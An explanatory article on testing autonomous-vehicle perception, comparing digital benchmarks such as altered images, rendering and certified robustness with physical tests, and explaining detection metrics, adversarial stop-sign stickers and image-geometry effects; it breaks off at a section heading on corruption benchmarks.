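# Digital benchmarks and physical testing of perception systems in autonomous vehicles

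## How vehicle perception is tested, and what it means for one test to predict another

The perception system of an autonomous vehicle consists of the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar or radar signals into a description of the road, its signs, and the people and vehicles using it. Cameras record images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Manufacturers combine these sensors in very different proportions. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar on current Tesla cars, compared with thirteen cameras, four lidar units and six radar units on Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxis. Each system has an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, light, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to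 work. For example, a low-speed shuttle designed for dry streets in daytime has a narrow operational design domain.

Test driving alone cannot show that such a system is good enough. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, note that a statistically sound comparison with the fatality rate of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and that a software change can require new evidence. Engineers therefore do much of their testing on digital benchmarks, which are fixed sets of stored, altered or rendered inputs used to score a perception model without a live sensor. In a physical test, a real sensor observes a real object or scene, whether or not a vehicle is driving. Digital tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Their value in a safety case, the structured argument that a system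 is acceptably safe for a stated use, depends on whether their results predict physical ones, and "predict" can mean several different things.

### From a stop sign to the brakes

A car with a camera behind its windshield approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. Light from the sign passes through the lens and falls on the image sensor, which converts it into electrical signals. An image processor turns these signals into a picture by reconstructing colour, setting brightness and white balance, and suppressing noise. Rain on the glass, a low sun or a poor exposure can spoil the picture before any neural network processes it.

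By similar triangles, a sign of width L at distance D from a camera with focal length f has a width of s = fL/D in the image. For example, if the focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels and the sign is 0.75 m wide, the sign appears about 17 pixels wide at 45 m and 50 pixels wide at 15 m.

A detector, nearly always a neural network, then processes the picture and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. The software drops boxes whose score is below a set threshold. A single frame has little effect on its own, because a tracker links detections across frames. It opens a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) took H = 4 and R = 6 from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu; H =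 3 and R = 5 from the open-source Autoware; and H = 4 and R = 40 from a research tracker.

The planner receives the list of tracks. If the list includes a stop sign, the planner sets a target speed that falls to zero at the stop line. A controller converts that target into throttle and brake commands. A car braking from 30 mph (13.4 m/s) stops in a distance of v²/2a, which is 15 m at a hard deceleration of 6 m/s² and 26 m at a gentler 3.4 m/s².

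A car can still stop for a sign that its detector misses in some frames. At 20 frames a second the car moves 0.67 m between frames, so it records about 45 frames as it goes from 45 m to 15 m from the sign. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 30% of them, each independently. The chance that a given run of six frames are all misses is 0.3⁶, less than one in a thousand, and the chance of such a run occurring anywhere in the approach is about 2%. With Apollo's settings the track would almost always survive. But real misses come in clusters, because glare or an awkward angle lasts for many frames, and this makes the track more likely to be deleted.

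### Detection rate, average precision and attack success rate

Ten frames from that approach, each with one stop sign in view, can illustrate the usual scores. If the detector finds the sign in seven frames, its detection rate, or recall, is 70%. If it also twice reports a stop sign where there is only a red awning, seven of its nine reports are right, so its precision is 78%.

A detector finds the sign if the box it reports overlaps the true box enough. Evaluators measure the overlap as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and the reported one is 10 pixels too far to the side, the ratio is 1,200/2,000, or 0.6, which counts as a detection at the common threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

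Average precision also takes the detector's confidence scores into account. It is calculated by ranking the nine reports from most to least confident and recording the precision at each correct one. If the two false reports rank sixth and eighth, precision is 1 at each of the first five signs found, 6/7 at the next and 7/9 at the last. The three signs the detector missed contribute zero, so the average over all ten is 0.66. If the two false reports instead had the highest confidence, the detection rate would still be 70%, but average precision would drop to 0.54 under the interpolation rule in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), which assigns each level of recall the highest precision at that level or any higher one.

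Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over object classes, and often over overlap thresholds. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025), a paper on detector design, gives the two common forms, one at an overlap of 0.50 and a stricter one averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A single mAP combines results for stop signs and parked cars, and for near and far objects, so nobody can tell from it whether a given car detects a given sign more than 15 m away.

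The attack success rate is the share of frames or trials in which a deliberately misleading pattern has its intended effect. For example, a detector might find a sign in seven of ten frames without a sticker meant to hide it, and in only four of ten with the sticker, all among the original seven. At least three values for the rate are then defensible. It is 60% if it counts every frame in which the sign goes undetected, because there are six of these in ten. It is 43% if it covers only the seven frames in which the detector originally found the sign, because it now misses the sign in three of them. If the rate instead measures whether the car fails to stop at the line, and the car still stops in its one trial, it is 0%.

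The choice of denominator also affects published figures. Wang and colleagues report an overall per-frame success rate of 71.2% for one printed sticker design against YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast detectors. This is the unweighted average over nine distance bands between 4 m and 45 m. In the five bands beyond 20 m, YOLOv2 did not detect the unaltered sign either. Between 10 m and 15 m, it detected the sign slightly more often with stickers (76.2% of frames) than without (71.3%). The stickers made detection worse only within 10 m, where a car travelling at 30 mph can no longer stop in time.

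### Kinds of test, in order of physical content

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six parts, any of which may be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its physical motion, and the computer and software that control it. The table sorts the common kinds of test roughly by how much of the set-up is physical. The last column marks closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions change what reaches its sensors next.

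| Test | Real | Simulated or absent | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stored images | The original photograph | The alteration; no live sensor, no vehicle | No |
| Rendered scenes | At most the driving software | Road, traffic, light, sensor, vehicle motion | Yes in a driving simulator, no for a fixed image set |
| Printed object before a camera | Object, light, camera | Usually planning, braking and traffic | Usually no |
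| Hardware or vehicle in the loop | The car's computer, or a whole car | Some or all of the traffic and sensor input | Yes |
| Track test | Car, sensors, road surface, weather | Nothing, but staff stage the traffic | Yes |
| Road driving | Everything | Nothing | Yes |

An altered stored image is a real photograph that an engineer has changed in software by rotating the sign, darkening the scene or pasting a pattern onto it. The engineer then runs the detector on the result. The camera never captured the alteration, so the image lacks the effects a real change would have had on the photograph. If the scene had really been darker, for example, the camera would have used a longer exposure, and the photograph would have had more blur and noise.

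Rendering replaces photographs entirely with computer-generated images. In a driving simulator such as the open-source CARLA, software models the street, the traffic, the sensor and the car, and when the car brakes, the next image changes accordingly. Images from a generator trained on real footage are still synthetic, however convincing they look.

Testing with a printed object restores real light and real optics at modest cost. Wang and colleagues printed stop signs on large sheets of paper, joined the sheets to full size and filmed the signs with a phone along a real road, from 45 m down to 4 m. They then randomly dropped stop-sign detections in a driving simulator to match the detection rates from the film, and checked whether the simulated car would stop. The experiment therefore tested sensing physically but braking only in simulation. Random dropping also spreads missed detections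 evenly within each band of distance, whereas they might cluster in a real approach.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests feed simulated inputs to the car's actual computer. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests use a whole car, but they differ in how much of the perception input is real. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two examples. Sim-on-Wheels keeps a real car with its real sensors and adds virtual road users, while AD-VILS keeps the real car's motion and computers but simulates the input to its perception software. AD-VILS is therefore a largely physical test of braking, but a simulated test of whether a camera can pick out a sign at dusk.

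On a test track, the car, road and weather are real, but staff arrange the encounters and use dummies in place of pedestrians. Tests with small model cars are cheaper, but success at that scale does not establish that a full-size vehicle would do as well. On public roads everything is real, but tests are hard to repeat because testers cannot recreate conditions such as the same low sun, and dangerous cases are rare. Testers can also run new software on the real images recorded during such a drive, but unlike in a road test, the software cannot change what happens next by braking.

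### Corruptions, attacks and realism

A corruption is a non-malicious degradation of an image, such as noise, blur, fog or low light. An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised to make a model err. A physical adversarial example is a print, sticker or other object placed in the scene. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, distinguish hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected, from appearing attacks, which make the system report a sign where there is none. An attacker with full access to the target model can mount a white-box attack. An attacker without that access can mount a black-box transfer attack by designing the pattern on a substitute model and trying it on the target.

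A failure rate means something different for corruptions and for attacks. If a detector misses 5% of signs in a set of fog images, and the images represent fog well, the figure estimates how often it will miss signs in fog. A sticker that succeeds in 60% of frames exposes a weakness that an optimiser found, but the 60% does not measure how often a car will meet such a sticker. Gupta and Passerone make the same distinction, treating weather, illumination and occlusion as conditions that may amplify or mask an attack, but not as attacks themselves.

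People also confuse robustness with fidelity. Robustness is how well a detector keeps working when conditions change, such as whether it still finds a sign when the image gets darker. Fidelity is how accurately a simulated element reproduces chosen properties of the real one. A detector can be robust to a simulated fog filter even if the filter looks nothing like real fog.

Not every visible flaw in a simulation affects the result. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of systems that detect cars from above, contrasts a digital patch, which has high resolution and acts as a light source, with its printed counterpart, which is coarser and reflects the surrounding light. The printed patch on the car was still nearly as effective. The reality gap is the difference between a result obtained with simulated elements and its real-world counterpart, so it has to be measured by comparing results rather than pictures.

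### Four senses of prediction

Suppose a laboratory tests three detectors on darkened images of stop signs, then on real stop signs at dusk, and allows each detector to miss at most 5% of the signs. All the numbers are invented.

| Detector | Missed, darkened images | Missed, real dusk | Digital verdict | Physical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | Pass | Fail |
| B | 4% | 40% | Pass | Fail |
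| C | 6% | 60% | Fail | Fail |

The digital test correctly predicts the ranking of the three systems, since A beats B and B beats C in both columns, but it doesn't predict their failure rates, which are off by a factor of ten. The correlation coefficient between the columns is still exactly 1, because correlation ignores scale. The digital result is therefore reliable enough for a buyer who only wants the best of the three, but not for an engineer who writes "misses 2% of signs at dusk" into a safety case.

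Rankings can also change between digital and physical tests. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patterns to hide cars from an overhead detector and tested several layouts. In digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's scores by 85.51% on average. In physical tests with printed patches, a patch on the roof worked better because it stayed in view. Choosing a layout from the digital scores would therefore have been a mistake, although the study ranked attacks rather than detectors.

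Ranking two detectors in the wrong order is harmless if they miss 20% and 21% of real signs, but not if they miss 20% and 60%. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a measure that accounts for this, the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real difference between the two. Robotics research also shows that a good record for one pairing of digital and physical tests does not carry over to another. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on one general-purpose simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with performance on real robots, so better scores tended to go with worse real performance. The correlation was 0.895 for simulations that mirrored the real set-up.

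The claim that a digital test predicts which cases fail physically is stronger than the claim that it predicts the failure rate. Checking it requires matched pairs, in which the same sign is tested at the same distance, angle and light, once in software and once in front of a camera. If a detector fails 50 of 1,000 such pairs digitally and 60 physically, the failure rates are close, at 5% and 6%, but as few as 30 pairs may fail in both tests. In that case, the digital test misses half of the physical failures, and 20 of its own 50 failures do not occur physically. Equal failure rates therefore do not show that the same cases failed, although agreement on every case would make the rates equal.

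The remaining sense concerns whether the vehicle outcome is the same, such as whether the car stops before the line or hits something. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put sixteen lidar detectors into otherwise identical driving software in CARLA. Average precision correlated strongly with the number of collisions (0.903 in absolute value) and a little less with CARLA's overall driving score (0.805). However, they computed precision from logs of the same simulated drives, so both measures are digital.

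The link looks weaker for models that map sensor input directly to a path or steering commands, with no separate detector. In an early simulator study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), squared error against an expert's actions identified the best-driving model in only six of twelve comparisons, while an error measure with a threshold did so in ten. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested the threshold measure on 82 model variants in harder simulated traffic, and it correlated with the driving score at only 0.56. They attribute this partly to most recorded driving being uneventful, which makes average error a poor measure of how a model handles the moments that matter. Equal errors can also have unequal consequences, since merging to one side may be safe while merging to the other causes a collision, and small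 errors compound in a closed loop.

### False confidence and false alarm

A digital test can give the wrong result in two ways, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence and false alarms. False confidence occurs when the simulation is easier than reality and hides a real failure, as with detectors A and B and the 30 matched scenes that failed only in front of the camera. A false alarm is a digital failure that does not recur in reality, like the 20 scenes that failed only in software. Engineers may then waste time investigating a quirk of the simulator, or even tune the detector to it. False confidence is more serious because it can put a defect on the road that nobody is looking for.

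The operational design domain determines which physical results are relevant to judging a digital one. If a shuttle never operates in snow, missing signs in real snow does not refute its digital pass. A physical pass can also mislead if the test conditions are easier than those in the domain. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed their printed signs on sunny days, so the detection rates from that footage are not enough to show that a system is reliable in a car that must also drive on wet nights.

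Finding false alarms and finding false confidence take different experiments. To find false alarms, engineers physically repeat the tests that the system failed digitally. To find false confidence, they must also repeat a sample of the tests it passed. Researchers who work on adversarial patterns have little reason to repeat the passes, so they print the patterns that worked on the screen. This lets them measure how much of an attack's effect survives printing, but not how many patterns that looked harmless on the screen would have worked in the street.

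## How rotation, distance and lighting change an image

A digital result can hold on the road only if the altered image resembles what a camera would have recorded. For a flat object such as a traffic sign, rotation and distance change the outline according to simple geometry, which software can reproduce almost exactly. Software reproduces fine detail less accurately. Lighting is the hardest to reproduce, because a stored photograph does not show what the sensor would have collected on a darker day.

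### Distance

By similar triangles, a point X metres to one side of the camera's axis and D metres ahead appears fX/D pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. A sign L metres wide, with edges at X and X + L, is therefore fL/D pixels wide in the image, however far to the side it stands. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 0.75 m sign is 15 pixels wide at 50 m and 75 pixels wide at 10 m. A letter stroke 4 cm wide covers four pixels at 10 m but less than one at 50 m.

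An engineer who has no photograph of the sign from 50 m can shrink one taken from 10 m to a fifth of its size. The outline will be right, but the picture will be too sharp. If the lens spreads each point of light over two pixels at both distances, a real photograph from 50 m would blur the 15-pixel sign by two pixels, whereas shrinking the close photograph reduces its blur to 0.4 pixels.

The shrunken picture may also have less noise than a real photo taken from farther away. In clear air, a sign is equally bright per pixel at 10 m and at 50 m, because less light reaches the lens from each square centimetre of the distant sign but each pixel covers more square centimetres. The random noise per pixel is therefore about the same at both distances. Software that shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of 25 pixels cuts that noise by a factor of √25, or 5. Software that keeps only every fifth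 pixel preserves the noise, but thin strokes may vanish or become jagged.

Smaller differences come from haze, which lowers the contrast of distant objects, and from the sign's position in the image. A sign 3 m to the side of the camera's axis appears 60 pixels from the centre of the image at 50 m and 300 pixels from it at 10 m, and most lenses distort more farther from the centre. A shrunken sign is probably easier to recognise than a distant one, so a test that uses shrunken signs is more likely to overstate a system's performance than to understate it.

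### Rotation

A sign can rotate in its own plane, like the hand of a clock, or turn away from the camera, like a door. In-plane rotation occurs when a post leans or the car rolls to one side. Rotation by an angle θ moves a pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of rotation, to (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ), and the sign keeps its size and shape.

Turning the sign away makes it narrower. Take a point a metres to the right of the sign's centre and b metres above it. If the sign is straight ahead at distance D and turns by an angle θ about its vertical axis, the point ends up a cos θ to the side and D + a sin θ ahead. Its position in the image is then

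u = f a cos θ / (D + a sin θ), v = f b / (D + a sin θ).

When the sign is small compared with its distance, putting its two edges, a = ±L/2, into the first formula gives a width very close to cos θ × fL/D. Since cos 60° is 0.5, turning the sign 60 degrees at 10 m narrows its image from 75 pixels to about 37.5. If the sign is square, the turn also makes its nearer edge taller than its farther edge, at 77.5 pixels compared with 72.6. At 3 m the edges would be 280 and 226 pixels tall, and the sign would look clearly lopsided.

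This mapping is a homography, meaning that it takes one flat surface to another and keeps straight lines straight. A 3 × 3 matrix H describes it. For the turned sign, the rows of H are (f cos θ, 0, 0), (0, f, 0) and (sin θ, 0, D), and u and v are the first two entries of H(a, b, 1) divided by the third. Simpler operations such as in-plane rotation, scaling and shearing are affine, meaning that the third row of H begins with two zeros. An affine operation can squeeze a sign to half its width but cannot make one edge taller than the opposite edge.

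*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form that relates two photographs of the same flat surface: H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K₀⁻¹. K₀ and K contain the focal length and image centre of the first and second views, R and t are the camera's rotation and displacement between them, and n and d give the direction the surface faces and its distance. The formula assumes that nothing passes in front of the sign and that the camera is an ideal pinhole or the engineer has corrected for its lens distortion.

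If the camera turns on the spot, t is zero and the sign's distance does not affect where it appears in the image. A 5-degree turn then moves a sign 87 pixels from the centre of the image but does not show it from a new viewpoint. "Five degrees of yaw" can therefore mean quite different tests, depending on whether the camera or the sign turned.

Even when the geometry is right, a rotated pixel usually falls between the pixels of the original, so software has to estimate its value. The standard method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the nearest four pixels. If an edge between black (0) and white (1) runs through the middle of a pixel, a row might read 0, 0.5, 1, 1. If the edge then moves half a pixel to the right, an ideal sensor records 0, 0, 1, 1, but interpolating the stored row gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, which is a softer edge. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which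 the software fills with black or with a mirrored copy of the picture. A photograph of a road sign taken from the front also does not show how much less of the headlights' beam its reflective coating returns at an angle.

### Light

An image can be dark because the scene was dimly lit, because the exposure was short, or because someone lowered the pixel values afterwards. The noise falls in proportion to the brightness only in the last case.

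Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The ratio of signal to this "shot noise" is N/√N, or √N, which is 100 for 10,000 photons and 10 for 100 photons. Dividing the stored values of a daylight photograph by 100 darkens it but leaves the ratio at 100, because 10,000 ± 100 becomes 100 ± 1. The darkened photograph therefore has ten times the signal-to-noise ratio of a real one taken at that light level. Noise from the camera's electronics increases the difference. If it adds an error equivalent to five photons, the real ratio in the dark falls to 100/√(100 + 25), or about 9, while the daylight ratio hardly changes.

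Cameras usually compress bright tones, so the stored values in an image are not proportional to light. Under a common rule, the stored value is the light level raised to the power 1/2.2. Halving a stored value then corresponds to cutting the light to 0.5^2.2, or 22%, of its original level, so a tester who halves the values to simulate half the light makes the scene much darker than intended. In an eight-bit file, which has 256 levels, dividing the stored values by 100 leaves at most four levels and removes most of the detail.

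The longer exposure in the dark also adds motion blur that brightness controls in software do not reproduce. During an exposure of a thousandth of a second, a car moving at 13.4 m/s covers 1.3 cm, and a sign 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side shifts by 0.4 pixels. In a thirtieth of a second, the car covers 45 cm and the sign smears over 14 pixels.

Colour, shadow and glare have to be simulated separately. Scaling the red, green and blue channels imitates a change from sunlight to a warmer lamp fairly well, but an old sodium street lamp emits almost a single wavelength, so the camera receives too little colour information to tell a red sign from a grey one. A shadow covers part of a sign, has an edge that a network may mistake for the edge of an object, and looks bluish because skylight still reaches it. Glare adds light, which lowers contrast. If white letters register 200 units on a red background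 of 50, the contrast is 4 to 1. If a dirty windshield scatters another 300 units of sunlight over both, the contrast drops to 500 to 350, or about 1.4 to 1. If the sensor saturates at 300 units, both register as 300 and the letters disappear.

Several of these effects usually occur at once. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) sort camera faults by whether they change the intensity of pixels, their position, or both. Their list includes low light, a saturated sensor, a curved windshield, misalignment and scratches. They count the feasible combinations within five groups of faults, from 12 for the environment to 108 for wear and misuse. Crossing the five groups would give about 80 million combinations, so no test programme can photograph them all, and engineers will continue to alter images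 despite the method's flaws.

### Rotations and shifts that fool a classifier

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can fool an image classifier by simply rotating and shifting the image. Most research on adversarial examples in the mid-2010s concerned faint noise that an optimiser had fitted to a particular image. The study tested each image at 775 combinations of 31 rotations, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, with rotations of up to 30 degrees in the plane and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size. An image counted as correct only if a standard classifier got every combination right. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

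With one random rotation and shift per image, accuracy on ImageNet was 63%. The classifier got 31% of images right under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift. The 63% estimates its accuracy if rotations and shifts are as large as those tested and all equally likely. Neither figure measures how often it would fail on a road, where signs rarely lean by 30 degrees.

Measured robustness depended as much on the search method as on the network. A gradient-based search, the usual way to find faint noise that fools a network, left ImageNet accuracy at 63%, twice the accuracy under an exhaustive grid search, and so made the classifier look much more robust than it was. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the angles that fool a network are scattered, so a classifier that is right at 10 and 20 degrees may still be wrong at 15. The effect persisted when they placed each image on a larger black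 canvas, so losing the corners of the picture was not the cause. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images helped a great deal on the digits and on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet. Training each time on the worst of ten random changes, and then taking a vote among the network's predictions for several altered copies of an image, raised worst-case ImageNet accuracy to 56%.

Newer and larger networks handle geometric changes better, but they still make errors. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, searched for the worst combination of geometric changes for 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness rose with the number of parameters. But *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, on shifts of a single pixel. Predictions based on its features stayed the same for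 less than 85% of random shifts, and for less than 63% of images when an adversary chose the shift. Shifts this small are ordinary in driving, because a car's camera moves its image by a pixel between almost any two frames.

### Checking that the steering stays the same

Labelling every altered image by hand would cancel the savings of a digital test. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, avoids this by checking the relation between two outputs instead of whether one is correct. A tester who does not know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program returns the same value for 37 and 397 degrees. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to three highly placed entries in a public competition, all networks that compute a steering angle from camera images. If adding fog or a slight shear to an image leaves the road unchanged, the steering angle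 should change little.

A car can follow the same road at slightly different steering angles, so testers must define how large a difference counts as an error. Tian and colleagues report an error when the squared difference between the network's steering angle on the altered image and the human driver's angle exceeds λ times the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. They measure angles in units of 25 degrees. For a network with a mean squared error of 0.06, setting λ to 5 allows a squared difference of up to 0.3, or a steering error of nearly 14 degrees.

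At that setting, the method reported 6,339 errors. The tested changes included blur, brightness, contrast, shifts, small rotations, and fog and rain made with image-editing filters. Fog accounted for 4,448 errors, 4,112 of them from one of the three networks. Tian and colleagues inspected the reports by hand and judged 130 to be false because the steering was safe. The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ. For rain, it falls from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10.

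DeepTest finds suspicious cases, but its counts are not failure rates. The manual check established that the steering was wrong for the image, but Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a real camera in fog might never produce such an image. When they retrained one network on filtered images, its error on other images with the same fog filter fell from 0.18 to 0.10, which shows that it had adapted to the filter. They also had to exclude large rotations, because the correct steering after a 30-degree rotation cannot be determined.

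Later tools keep the consistency check but replace the filters with generative models. *DeepRoad* (2018) used a generative network to turn fine-weather scenes into rainy ones. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, the technology behind current image generators, to change one feature of a real driving photograph at a time. One of its rules is that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 m ahead in its lane. Repainting that vehicle blue, green or teal consistently produced images on which the tested system broke the rule. Cameras will certainly encounter blue cars in real driving. The question of whether fog and rain filters resemble real weather belongs with the corruption benchmarks, which apply those filters systematically.

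### Certificates over a whole range

Because the failing angles are scattered, no finite list of tests can rule out a failure between two tested angles. A certificate can rule out failures within a range because it is a proof that the network's answer stays the same for every value in that range, such as every rotation of one image between −10 and 10 degrees.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which computes such proofs for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting. As the image rotates, the value of each pixel traces a curve. DeepG samples the curve at several angles and draws one straight line just below the samples and another just above them. The curve might still cross a line between two samples, so DeepG calculates how fast the gap between curve and line can change. If the gap changes by at most 0.1 per degree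 and the samples are one degree apart, no point is more than half a degree from a sample, so moving the line 0.05 away from the curve ensures that the curve can't cross it. A verifier then carries these limits through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified.

DeepG is slow, and took 211 seconds per image for small digits when Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Certified geometric robustness*. Their own version, Super-DeepG, replaces the repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, and it certified the same share of digits in 0.4 seconds. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) had earlier built a verifier fast enough to use during training and applied it to a driving network,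 which they describe as a first. Its speed comes with weaker results on networks without that special training. On one such CIFAR-10 network, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 23% of images with it, compared with 65% with Super-DeepG.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical method called transformation-specific smoothing. Its classifier runs a network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most likely label. Suppose the alterations are brightness shifts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, and the network labels 90% of the copies "stop sign". Brightening the original image moves the whole bell curve by the same amount. The classifier's label cannot change until that amount exceeds 10 × 1.28, or 12.8 grey levels. The factor 1.28 is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves 10% of the curve beyond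 it.

The argument works because two successive brightness shifts are equivalent to a single shift, as long as no pixel reaches its minimum or maximum value. Two rotations are not exactly equivalent to one because each requires its own interpolation, so Li and colleagues have to bound that error separately. The certificate covers the voting classifier, not the network inside it. It also relies on sampled probabilities, which is why Cohen and colleagues do not accept smoothing for detecting runways from aircraft. Such protection can still be worthwhile, since Li and colleagues report that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

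Camera-motion smoothing, which Hu, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies the voting idea to movements of the camera. Durand and colleagues point out that the approach needs a dense three-dimensional scan of the scene to compute the shifted views. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a camera-motion benchmark for exact verifiers that Hu and Liu's group supplied. The benchmark uses indoor objects and ranges such as 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 30 mph travels in less than a microsecond.

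Flat signs do not need a scan, because the homography gives every view. Durand and colleagues used it to extend DeepG-style proofs from affine operations to perspective. In the table's MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and traffic-sign rows, the share of certified images is out of 100 test images.

| Change | Images | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane rotation, ±30° | MNIST digits | 98% | Cohen and colleagues |
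| In-plane rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 65% | Cohen and colleagues |
| In-plane rotation, ±5° | TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet | 18% | Cohen and colleagues |
| In-plane rotation, ±30°, with voting | ImageNet | 30.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Camera roll, 0–5° | CIFAR-10 | 69% | Durand and colleagues |
| Camera yaw, 0–5° | CIFAR-10 | 7% | Durand and colleagues |
| Any one camera rotation of 0–5° or movement of 0–1 m | German traffic signs | 0% | Durand and colleagues |
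| Camera rotation, 1° | Runway photographs | 1% | Durand and colleagues |

The networks differ from row to row, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. The two camera results for CIFAR-10 can be compared with each other. Developers often include in-plane rotation in training, but these two results show that robustness to it is a poor predictor of robustness to changes in perspective.

A network can be correct on every rotated image and still not be certified, because the straight lines enclose more images than rotation can produce and the verifier must prove the network correct on all of them. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of digit images when they split the 60-degree range into 6-degree pieces, and 98% with the same network when they used 1-degree pieces. On traffic signs, 178 checks ran out of time. Durand and colleagues nevertheless attribute the zero mostly to the networks,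 which had already proved brittle against much simpler changes.

Researchers have begun to extend certificates from image labels to actions. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) aims to bound the actions a robot may take when its view shifts. Such bounds are more relevant to driving than guarantees about image labels.

### The mathematical operation and the camera

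Strictly speaking, all these proofs concern a mathematical operation and not a camera. The certified set in DeepG and Super-DeepG consists of the images that bilinear interpolation produces from one stored photograph. In the half-pixel example above, an ideal sensor recorded 0, 0, 1, 1 and interpolation gave 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, so a photograph of the moved edge may lie outside the set the verifier checked.

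The way a test fills the empty border of a transformed image can change the result. Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images against 2.5 degrees of camera yaw when they filled the border with black, and 42% when they mirrored the picture into it. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with one kind of border lost much of their accuracy when tested with the other. A real camera produces neither border, since it records more of the street. On the traffic signs, though, the result was zero with either border.

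The objection would be much weaker if engineers measured the mismatch. They could photograph a sign at known angles, compare each photograph with the software version, and note the largest difference at any pixel. A certificate that covered every rotation plus any pixel error up to that size would cover those photographs. However, interpolation alone produced differences of 0.25 in the example, and proofs for colour photographs usually cover errors of a few hundredths at most. Engstrom and colleagues found that the harm from rotations and pixel noise roughly adds up, so a network certified against each separately may fail when they occur together. Engineers could reduce the error by comparing images after the lens blur has softened their edges, or by starting from a sharper original.

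Even a certificate with such a margin would apply to only one photograph. The 98% in the table is a share of 100 stored digits, whereas the next sign on the road comes with a new background and new dirt. Cohen and colleagues also cover only classification, which assigns a label to a picture, but a car must first find the sign in the street. Unlike ordinary testing, a certificate rules out failures between the tested angles, though only for known images and under a stated model of how they change.

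That model describes the geometry of a flat sign well, and an engineer can measure its remaining errors. It is much less accurate for lighting. A certificate of robustness to brightness changes covers images in which every pixel is brightened or darkened by the same rule. A classifier could be certified for every brightness down to a hundredth of daylight and still misread a sign at dusk, because none of the certified images would contain the noise that appears when a pixel catches only 100 photons.

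## Simulated image corruptions compared with real weather and light

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed list of degradations, at several strengths, to a labelled set of clean images and measures how far a model's score falls. The original labels remain valid because the added fog or noise doesn't move the objects.

### Corruption types, severity levels and scores

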